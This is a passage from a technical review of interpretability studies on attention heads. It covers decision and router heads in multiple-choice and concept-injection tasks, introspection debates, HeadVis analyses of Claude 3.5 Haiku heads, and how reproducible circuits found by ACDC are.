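The studies that trace individual heads used different models, so one can compare only what the heads do.

| Heads | Attend from the last token to | What identifies the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter heads (Chinchilla) | The label of the right option | The query |
| Content gatherers (Chinchilla) | The end of the right option's text | Unknown |
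| Answer heads (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | The tokens of the right option | "Correct answer" features in the keys |
| Decision heads (Sun and colleagues) | Mostly the line break after the chosen option | A direction in the keys |

Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closer to the content gatherers than to the correct letter heads, and the decision heads' attention patterns support this. The decision heads also resemble the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since both use a largely constant query to find an option through information in that option's keys. A correct letter head could act later in the same process. Once an earlier head has brought an option's identity to the last token, the correct letter head can use it to form a query and find the label. This would fit the order in which Wong and colleagues could decode the position and the letter, but no one has yet traced the whole sequence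 in a single model.

The name "correct answer" may also be too strong. Activation along the direction that Sun and colleagues found rises at a false option when a passage argues for it, so the direction tracks something closer to the option the context favours. Kamath and colleagues did not test their features against misleading text, so those features and this direction may or may not be the same thing. In the persuaded runs, probes on the vectors from which the decision heads compute their keys could still tell tokens of the right option from tokens of the promoted one with 81% to 90% accuracy. But the passage names the promoted option and not the right one, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which option the passage mentioned, and its accuracy does not establish that the model still represents the truth while giving the wrong answer.

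All the prompts in the persuasion study put the question and the passage before the list of options, which allows the options' keys to determine the choice. If the options came first, their keys could not depend on the question or the passage, and a query that only scales the scores would select the same option whatever the model was asked. The model would need a query that changes with the question, or would have to choose in some other way.

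## How does a model report a change to its own activations?

Researchers have added a vector to a model's residual stream without changing the prompt, then asked the model whether anything has changed. The model can't get the answer from the text, as it can with a multiple-choice question, but models sometimes answer correctly. Some of the attention heads involved appear to be the same ones that choose a lettered option in multiple-choice questions.

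### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026) introduced the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and called it concept injection. The vector for "bread" is the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, added a concept's vector to the residual stream, and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about.

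An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought in 100 runs without an injection. In one failed run, with the vector for "ocean" injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

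Lindsey tested whether the vectors just make a model more likely to say yes by injecting them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in yeses. But the experiment wasn't designed to identify the mechanism, and another language model had to score the free-form replies.

### Ten positions and one answer

Zou and colleagues' task needs no judge. They give the model a list of ten words ("TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore" and so on) and tell it that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model must answer with that word's label, or "none" if no vector was added. Zou and colleagues compare the logits of the eleven permitted answers at the first output token, before the model has written anything it could use as a clue.

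They added the vectors at layer 3 in Qwen3-4B and at layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B. The change is large because each vector is three to six times as long as the one it is added to. The table averages over six kinds of label: digits, letters and number words, each in the usual order and shuffled.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
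| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The models also beat 10% when the labels were shuffled, so they don't depend on a fixed link between list position and label. The averages don't show that some results were poor. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of the runs that had no injection.

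These figures are also for concepts the researchers chose because they worked well. They screened a large vocabulary on separate prompts, tested the 3,000 most promising words more fully, and kept the 300 that the models located best. With ordered digits, a sample of 100 of these 300 words gave 48.3% in Qwen, 69.3% in Llama and 83.7% in Gemma. A sample of 100 from the 300 lowest-ranked of the 3,000 gave 1.7%, 21.0% and 18.3%.

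Zou and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they injected nothing and replaced a word in the list with the concept word. The models picked out its position at most 11% of the time, so the word's meaning alone doesn't explain the result. In the other, they injected random directions scaled to the same length as the concept vectors. Accuracy was 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and zero in Gemma, and the models named a position about as often as with no injection.

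The second control shows that the size of a change alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence that concepts are special, because the researchers screened the concepts for success but not the random directions. In Qwen, the poorly located concepts did hardly better than random directions (1.7% against 0.8%). The gap was clearer in the other two models.

### From the layer to the router heads

To find where the answer forms, Zou and colleagues first examined the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, the vectors already differed between runs where the model would answer with a position and runs where it would answer "none". They then sorted the vectors at each layer into ten clusters, without using the true positions, and checked how well the clusters matched those positions. The match improved sharply at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, layer 17 of 32 in Llama and layer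 29 of 48 in Gemma.

This evidence is correlational. The clusters will follow the positions only if position is one of the main differences between the vectors, so a trained probe might well find the position in an earlier layer. The jump is a good guide to which layer to search, but it doesn't show where the model first computes the position.

Zou and colleagues got causal evidence from patching. In runs with an injection, they reset one head at a time, at the last token, to its output from the run without the injection. Resetting most heads barely changed accuracy. The exceptions, which they call router heads, were one or two heads per model in the layer where the jump occurs: 24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen, 17.24 in Llama, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma.

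All of these heads except 29.1 have the same numbers as the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in their study of persuasion, in the same or closely related models. The two groups also behave similarly. Decision heads attend mostly to the line break after the chosen option, and an injection makes router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. The new task is effectively a multiple-choice question with eleven options, so the model may simply be using the heads it normally uses to choose an option.

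Zou and colleagues tested whether this attention matters by injecting a vector at one word and forcing the router heads to attend only to the token after another word. Qwen named this other word in 63% of runs, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. They named the word with the injection in 2%, 4% and 28% of runs, respectively. Nothing had been injected at the other word, so the values there must already carry its position. The router heads therefore seem to affect the answer mainly through where they attend. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which still named the injected word more often than the other word when the labels were ordered digits.

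### The gate heads

Zou and colleagues learned two masks over the heads in the layers before the jump, one to trigger reports and one to suppress them. Each mask jointly selected 32 heads, which they call gate heads. The table shows how often the models named any position, right or wrong.

| Model | No injection | No injection, gate heads from an injected run | Injection | Injection, gate heads reset |
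|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 41.8% | 62.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% | 19.3% |

The researchers chose the heads using only ordered digits, so the results for the other five kinds of label are a test of whether the heads' role carries over.

Resetting the gate heads might prevent a report only because the router heads then have no position to pass on. To rule this out, the researchers reset the gate heads but supplied the router heads' outputs from an injected run. Even then, Qwen named a position in only 24% of runs, Llama in 46% and Gemma in 26%. The two groups' roles aren't fully separate, however, because resetting the router heads alone also made reports less common, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

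A crossed test separates the effects of the two groups of heads more directly. Zou and colleagues took a run without an injection and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The answer matched the router heads' position in 38.0% of runs in Qwen, 37.8% in Llama and 40.1% in Gemma. It matched the gate heads' position in only 2.9%, 3.2% and 4.9%.

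Most of the remaining answers in Qwen and Gemma were "none". In Llama, about a third of all answers named one of the eight positions unrelated to either injection. Llama often names a position when nothing has been injected, so increasing its tendency to report probably produces some wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Why are some concepts easier to locate?

The injected vectors all have the same length relative to the stream, yet models locate some concepts far better than others. Zou and colleagues compared how the gate heads respond to 100 well-located concepts and 100 poorly located ones. Write $q$, $k_j$, $v_j$ and $A_j$ for a head's query at the last token and its keys, values and attention weights without an injection. A prime marks the same quantity with an injection, and $\Delta$ is the difference. The changes in the score and in the head's output $a$ then split exactly:

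$$\Delta s_j = \frac{q'\cdot\Delta k_j + \Delta q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \Delta a = W_O\sum_j A'_j\,\Delta v_j + W_O\sum_j \Delta A_j\,v_j.$$

The first term on each side also contains the interaction between the two changes. The researchers removed the terms one at a time from the gate heads that trigger reports. The table gives accuracy on the well-located concepts.

| Model | Nothing removed | Key change | Query change | Value change | Attention change |
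|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% | 4.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 54.3% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 58.2% | 83.1% | 13.9% | 74.1% |

These interventions show that the changed keys and values affect the answer. Removing the value change roughly keeps the new attention pattern but restores the heads' old values, and Qwen and Gemma could then hardly do the task. Removing the key change leaves the new values in place, and both models still did fairly well. Unlike the router heads, the gate heads seem to act more through their values than through where they attend.

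Llama depends on these heads much less. It was still right 49.8% of the time when the researchers removed both parts of the output change. These heads are enough to trigger a report in Llama, but other heads can evidently produce one too.

A change in the keys can have a strong effect because it is large or because the query responds to it strongly. To separate the two, the researchers stacked the key changes at the ten tokens after the listed words into a matrix $\Delta K$ and took its singular value decomposition:

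$$\Delta K = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \Delta K\,q' = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot q')\,u_r.$$

Each piece has a size $\sigma_r$, an alignment $v_r\cdot q'$ with the query, and a vector $u_r$ that distributes the effect over the ten tokens. If two key changes both have size 10, but the query's component is 2 along the first and 1 along the second, the first changes the scores twice as much. The same method works for the value changes, with the attention weights in place of the query.

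The next table shows the average for well-located concepts divided by the average for poorly located ones. It uses the largest piece of the key change and the five largest pieces of the value change.

| Model | Size of key change | Alignment with query | Size of value change | Alignment with attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 1.80 | 1.12–1.22 | 1.49–3.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.13–1.48 |
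| Gemma-3-12B | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.09–1.18 | 1.37–2.90 |

The well-located concepts differ from the others more in alignment than in size. In Qwen, they raised the gate heads' score at the right token by 1.70 on average, compared with 0.32 for the others. Rises of these sizes multiply a token's weight relative to unaffected tokens by about 5.5 and 1.4, respectively.

This comparison is correlational. The researchers did not change the alignment of a poorly located concept to test whether the model would then locate it, but they name this as a next step. The small differences in size are also less surprising than they may look, because the experiment starts by giving every concept's vector the same relative length.

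It is also unclear whether the gate heads cause the difference in alignment. The query at the last token changes much less than it would if each concept produced its own query, so most of the difference probably lies in the direction of the key changes, which earlier layers produce. One could say that the gate heads read some concepts better, or that earlier layers turn some concepts into a signal that the gate heads can read.

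Zou and colleagues intervened on the output side by removing the five largest pieces of the value change from each gate head. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen, from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma. Removing all the other pieces lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points. So a few directions in the output matter a lot, at least in Qwen and Gemma, but the experiment doesn't test whether alignment explains why some concepts do better than others.

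### An account in terms of MLP features

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly different explanation in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts, using a prompt much like Lindsey's and a language model as judge. Gemma detected about 39% of injections at layer 37 and gave no false alarms.

They found little sign that particular attention heads matter. Removing any one layer's attention hardly changed the detection rate. For the 50 heads that seemed most relevant, they trained probes on the residual stream before and after each head's output was added, to tell detected concepts from undetected ones. No head noticeably improved the probes. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

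To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are networks that researchers train separately to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features. Two kinds of feature stood out:

- Gate features promote the answer "No". The strongest is most active when there is no injection, and falls as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction. Many of these features respond to text that leads up to a "no".
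- Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gate features. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and changes of subject.

In this account, an injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gate features, and the model stops giving its default "No". The evidence for the gate features is fairly strong. Returning the top 200 to their normal levels during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed levels into runs without an injection raised detection to as much as 25.1%.

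The evidence carriers do suppress the strongest gate feature, since removing them roughly doubled its activation. But Macar and colleagues had to reset about 441,000 of them to cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. This supports the general idea that the evidence is scattered, but it doesn't show much about what any one carrier contributes.

The same study found that models can fail to report an injection for reasons unrelated to how well they register it. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, but it also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

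### One mechanism in different units?

Both studies describe a model that denies the injection by default unless a signal from the injection overcomes that denial. The gate heads and the gate features work in opposite directions. A gate feature is active when the model says "No", while the gate heads' outputs from an injected run make the model name a position. If the two belong to one mechanism, the gate heads would be more like the evidence carriers, or like a step between the evidence carriers and the gate features.

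The tasks may explain much of the difference. Zou and colleagues added the vector at one word early in the prompt, and the answer forms at the last token. Only attention heads can carry information from one to the other, so some heads must matter. Lindsey added the vector at every token from just before the question to the end of the answer, so it was already present where the answer formed and no head had to carry it there. The evidence carriers in Gemma 3 27B are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and Macar and colleagues measured them at the last token of the prompt. This suggests that the vector was already present where the answer formed in their experiment too.

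The methods also differ in what they could detect. Macar and colleagues removed attention one layer at a time, which could miss a group of heads spread over several layers if the heads in the other layers made up for the loss. They acknowledge that the role of attention remains unclear. Zou and colleagues searched only for heads and left the MLPs for later work. They also object that a transcoder is an approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation.

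It's quite possible, then, that gate heads bring evidence of a change to the last token and the MLPs there turn it into an answer. But no one has run both analyses on the same model and task. A direct test would be to reset the gate heads in the ten-position task and see whether features that promote "none" become more active.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could succeed on Lindsey's task through a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In that task, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is odd" are true in exactly the same runs, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model is reporting.

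They added a third condition in which they injected nothing but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". When asked to choose whether or not there had been an injection, Gemma-3-27B reported one in 48.5% of these runs, 10.9% of the runs that really had one, and none of the ordinary runs. In another version, the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B reported 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation.

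This is good evidence that the models' reports don't specifically track changes to their activations. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring in general, as Singh and colleagues point out. A system could monitor its own states without detecting whether a strange state came from the text or from an intervention.

Zou and colleagues reply that a general anomaly detector should also respond to random directions of the same length, and their models didn't. This rules out a detector that responds only to length. But a detector might respond to unusual activity along the directions a model normally uses and ignore random directions, most of which may barely affect later components. Claude Opus 4.1 did report random vectors in 9 of 100 runs when Lindsey made them much longer.

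The test with replaced words is also inconclusive. One unrelated word in a list of ten is hardly an anomaly, and it influences the model much less than a paragraph about being obsessed with sushi. A closer test would use text to make one of the ten words stand out strongly, then check whether the model names that word and whether the same gate heads are responsible.

Zou and colleagues' other reply is that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They adopt Lindsey's four criteria for a report to be introspective:

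- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- The influence is internal, so the model can't have inferred the state from its own earlier output.
- It comes from a representation of the state, and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

The accuracy figures and interventions support the first two, and the design of the ten-position task satisfies the third. The fourth is the hardest to establish, and Lindsey had only indirect evidence for it. Zou and colleagues argue that their gating result helps, because when the gate heads were reset, supplying the position wasn't enough to produce a report.

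This shows that the model doesn't turn the position straight into a label. But a simple device could also have two stages, with one part that detects a change and another that locates it. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable without anything in it representing the vector as one of its own states, and adding a second part to locate the change wouldn't alter that.

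### Does the mechanism settle whether this is introspection?

Whether the same heads count as introspective depends a good deal on the definition. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data alone. The position of a newly injected vector seems to qualify. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as latent reasoning over the model's own policy (its way of responding to inputs) and attributes it to a different mechanism called attention diffusion. Reporting a vector's position doesn't obviously involve reasoning about a policy. Singh and colleagues require a representation that is about another of the model's representations, which no one has yet demonstrated for these heads.

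A more detailed account of the gate heads' queries and keys wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Close alignment between a key change and a query explains why a report occurs, but it also explains the model's answer when a persuasive passage changes the keys of an answer option, and few people would call that introspection. If the router heads and the decision heads are the same heads, their role in the report is not specific to self-knowledge.

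Further experiments could make one reading more plausible. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a supposed monitoring signal responds to different kinds of abnormal processing, whether it can be separated from the cue that triggers it, and whether the model uses it for anything else, such as expressing less confidence. To test the gate heads, researchers could inject vectors without mentioning injections in the prompt and see whether the heads' outputs make the model answer an ordinary question more cautiously.

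## Does the mechanism hold on other inputs, and is it the only one that fits?

Researchers usually work out what an attention head does from prompts written for one task, such as choosing a lettered option. An explanation that fits those prompts can still be misleading. The head may do something else on other text, which researchers can find out only by trying new inputs. A different set of heads and connections may also fit the same prompts equally well, so researchers need to search for alternative explanations and compare what they predict.

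### A looser kind of induction

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text, using a tool they built, also called HeadVis. The tool shows the passages where a head attends most strongly, plots the head's queries, keys and outputs, and splits individual attention scores and outputs into contributions from features.

The simplest case was an induction head. Scoring heads for prefix matching in ordinary text is an automatic way to find such heads. High-scoring heads in the early layers often copy literal repeats. The score counts only exact repeats, so it misses a good deal in the middle layers.

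In one poem, a middle-layer head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then took in a line break and made a line break more likely, as it does in a literal induction head, so only the matching was looser. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms, or the first items of two lists.

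Someone who had tested the poetry head only on repeated random tokens would have described its copying correctly and its matching too narrowly.

### One head, three unrelated behaviours

Earlier work had identified a head in an early layer that helps the model track the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the broader sample, Luger and colleagues found that it also does two other things:

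- It connects the two tokens of a year. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It connects the pieces of a long word, attending for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. To check whether the head itself processes them differently, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

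Clusters alone would be weak evidence, since vectors can differ along directions that don't affect the attention score. Here the clusters match what is visible from the tokens, so the case for three behaviours is fairly strong. A better test, which Luger and colleagues propose but have not run, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

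A correct description of what a head does can still misstate which inputs it covers. In the examples, the head seemed to handle every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature contributions had revealed this limit.

A head like this also complicates ablation, because removing it to study line breaks removes its contribution to years and long words too. That would hardly matter on prompts that contain neither, but on ordinary text the damage would come from losing all three contributions.

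### A head that selects more than answers

Another of the four heads helps Claude 3.5 Haiku fetch the right letter in the multiple-choice questions that Kamath and colleagues studied. The passages where it was most active included no multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so training is unlikely to have produced a head just for them.

This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so principal component analysis was no help, and Luger and colleagues examined the features instead. In every example they examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched key features that mark some content as relevant with query features that are active when the model is about to produce that content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the right option. The same pattern appeared in a sentiment classification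 task and in a dialogue between two speakers.

But the features differed. The query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one general behaviour, or many separate ones that happen to look alike.

The researchers multiplied the direction of the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar key. The closest ones also marked relevant content, and many were not specific to multiple-choice questions. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. When the researchers ran the same check on the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

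This is reasonable evidence for one general behaviour, because a query that matches one of these keys will tend to match the others. But there are only a handful of examples, and "attends to relevant content" is vague enough to fit many patterns of attention. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single behaviour but say they are not fully convinced. They would need a more precise description before they could check the head's other examples for exceptions.

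Kamath and colleagues' experiments still show what the head does in multiple-choice questions, but the name "answer selection" turned out to be too narrow.

### The head that finds the foreign city

In the last head, which is in a middle layer, the tokens with the most attention were mostly places, with some people and teams. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head might avoid attending between things that belong together.

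Luger and colleagues tested the idea on 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing one of the five cities at random would give the foreign one 20% of the time.

The head's weights suggest how this works. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's query and key matrices are applied, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so these matrices reverse the relationship.

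The head lowers the scores of the domestic cities, so the softmax gives the foreign city a larger share of the attention, even though the head doesn't seem to detect the foreign city itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the four domestic cities each have a score of −3 and the foreign one has a score of 0. Among these five, the foreign city gets $1/(1+4e^{-3})$, or 83%, of the attention.

The mechanism is clear on these sentences but much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region.

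In one puzzling example, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head read those features through its keys. The attention to "a" fell to 8% when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 10% when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital.

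This fits the idea that the head suppresses things that belong together. But with the 51 other African countries the median was only 27%, so a mismatch with Zambia can't by itself explain why "Ivory" gave "a" 87%. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

The 98% figure is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but we can learn little from it about how much of the head's activity the mechanism explains. It is therefore not enough to justify calling this the foreign-city head.

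### Does the circuit for "Mary" and "John" depend on the wording?

The sentences that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit in GPT-2 small put the two names in either order. Franco and colleagues tested whether this order matters using ACC++, their method for tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. They balanced their prompts across the two orders and 15 wordings, and traced only the prompts that the model completed correctly. They grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared, counting two connections as the same only if they also used the same singular direction.

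In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they split into more groups, all small, according to the wording. Averaging over all the prompts would hide both patterns.

Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appeared in both of GPT-2 small's groups but received different signals in each. When the prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 then attended to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, the signals had vaguer descriptions about repetition and parallel structure. The signals reaching head 9.9's query in the two groups had a negative cosine similarity.

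Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small identifies the right name by different mechanisms in the two cases, but there may be only one. Wang and colleagues found that the heads acting on the name movers' queries mostly carry the position of the repeated name. If a head writes a vector in one direction when that name came first and in the opposite direction when it came second, the two signals will have a negative similarity even though the head follows a single rule. The different descriptions are evidence for two mechanisms, but automatic descriptions like these are often inaccurate. Swapping the signals between the two kinds of prompt would be a better test.

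Either way, "name mover" remains a good label for what head 9.9 writes. What it reads seems to vary with the prompt.

The circuit also varies with the language of the prompt. Franco and colleagues traced the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits. The correlation between syntactic distance and circuit distance was 0.83, though four languages give only six pairs.

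The original circuit also failed systematically on certain harmless inputs in work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites. The circuit's published faithfulness of 87% doesn't rule this out, because that figure compares average logit differences. The circuit could reach 87% by doing slightly worse than the full model on every sentence, or by matching it on most sentences and failing badly on the rest.

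### Is layer 17 head 24 one head with two names?

Sun and colleagues call head 17.24 of a Llama model a decision head, and Zou and colleagues call a Llama head with the same number a router head. These are the same head only if both groups used the same model, and this needs checking.

| Persuasion study | Decision heads | Injection study | Router heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17.24 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.24 |
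| Gemma-3-12B-it | 29.11 | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 29.1, 29.11 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 24.29, 24.31 | Qwen3-4B-IT | 24.29, 24.31 |

The Llama models are different releases with different weights, so strictly speaking these are two heads. The number 24 is arbitrary, because reordering the heads within a layer, while keeping each with its shared keys and values, would not change what the model computes. If the two models had been trained from separate random starting points, we would have no reason to expect the head numbers to match. The match may mean that Llama 3.1 inherited weights from Llama 3, which one could check by comparing the two heads' matrices.

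The evidence is better for Gemma, where the model names agree, than for Qwen, where "Qwen3-4B-IT" doesn't specify a release. The overlap in Qwen still makes coincidence less likely. Gemma's head 29.1 is the exception, but even it ranked fifth out of 768 heads when Sun and colleagues restored heads one at a time. The studies are not fully independent, since they share three authors and use similar patching methods. But both tested every head, and it would be surprising if they had found the same few by chance.

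So Gemma's head 29.11 very probably matters for both tasks. Its attention behaves similarly in both, but nobody has shown that it recognises the token it attends to in the same way. To test this, one could inject a concept into Gemma at one of the ten words, check whether the next token moves along the key direction that steers the decision heads, and then see whether removing that movement stops the model from naming the word.

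The ranking of heads also changes with the task. In Sun and colleagues' web-page task, restoring head 28.6 in Gemma raised the probability of the original choice by 32.60 percentage points, compared with 27.57 for head 29.11, though the 95% intervals overlap. When OLMo-2 was given a good reason to change its answer, the leading head was 18.18, which produced the supported answer in 61.0% of cases, compared with 40.4% for the decision head, 18.19. Head 18.18 had been a distant second in the main persuasion test. Researchers who began with one of these other tasks might have called a different head the "decision head".

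### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The comparisons so far test whether a head keeps its role when the input changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit.

One experiment used a meaningless copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and it has to produce the target. This rule is the same in all five conditions. In four of them, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, with a different band for each condition, from rare to common. The fifth mixed the bands in proportion to how often each word occurs in the training data.

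The circuits came from an automated method called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph in which each edge is a connection from one head or MLP to a later one. For each edge, ACDC replaces the value carried with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. Running it on three samples of prompts for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions gave 75 circuits.

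In the table, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Accuracy is how often a circuit gives the right word when the researchers corrupt all the edges outside it.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
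| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words share little more than a third of their edges, but this doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Two circuits extracted for the same frequency band share hardly more than that, and a circuit from one band works almost as well on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

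Pythia-1.4B is an exception to the average pattern. Its circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while its circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being somewhat larger and tending to include the edges that the others use. That is plausible, but it means that the circuits are largely, though not fully, interchangeable, because a circuit found on common words alone would have missed something that the model needs for rare ones.

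### What the circuits have in common

Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. When Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept edges found in three or four conditions, the larger set recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is evidently too strict. If two edges have the same function, ACDC may keep one in some conditions and the other in the rest, so neither counts as shared.

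In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer, as induction heads do, belonged to the strict core. The explanation that the model copies with induction heads therefore holds for all the circuits, although their exact edges differ.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that when they added edges specific to one band to the strict core, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as that band did. But in every model, that band's gain equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The paper also reports that edges found in only one condition close almost none of that gap, so the added edges may have included everything outside the strict core. If so, this test mostly repeats the comparison of full circuits in the table.

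They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time. Copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in compatible ways across bands, but not that it computes the answer the same way in each.

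### Does a test keep the edges or the whole component?

How well a circuit appears to work depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C, and the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. An edge-level evaluation gives B the clean output of A and C the corrupted one. A source-level evaluation gives both heads the clean output, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

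In symbols, let $C$ be the circuit's edges and $(u,v)$ any edge in the model. The edges that stay clean are

$$\text{edge level: } (u,v)\in C, \qquad \text{source level: } (u,v) \text{ such that } (u,w)\in C \text{ for some } w.$$

The second set always contains the first and can be much larger. For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level. In Pythia-70M the difference was 22 points.

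Bayat Makou and colleagues measured these differences on the strict core, which is incomplete by design, so other published circuits won't necessarily show the same 85-point difference. The example still shows that an evaluation can hide missing connections, since a set of edges that hardly does the task by itself looks almost perfect when evaluated at source level.

Source-level evaluation is a valid test of whether a set of components is enough when all their outgoing connections work. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test was similarly permissive, because it left all the connections among the circuit's heads intact. Their 87% result therefore supports the choice of heads more strongly than the particular routes between them. The evidence for those routes comes from path patching.

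### Could these tests have found a real difference?

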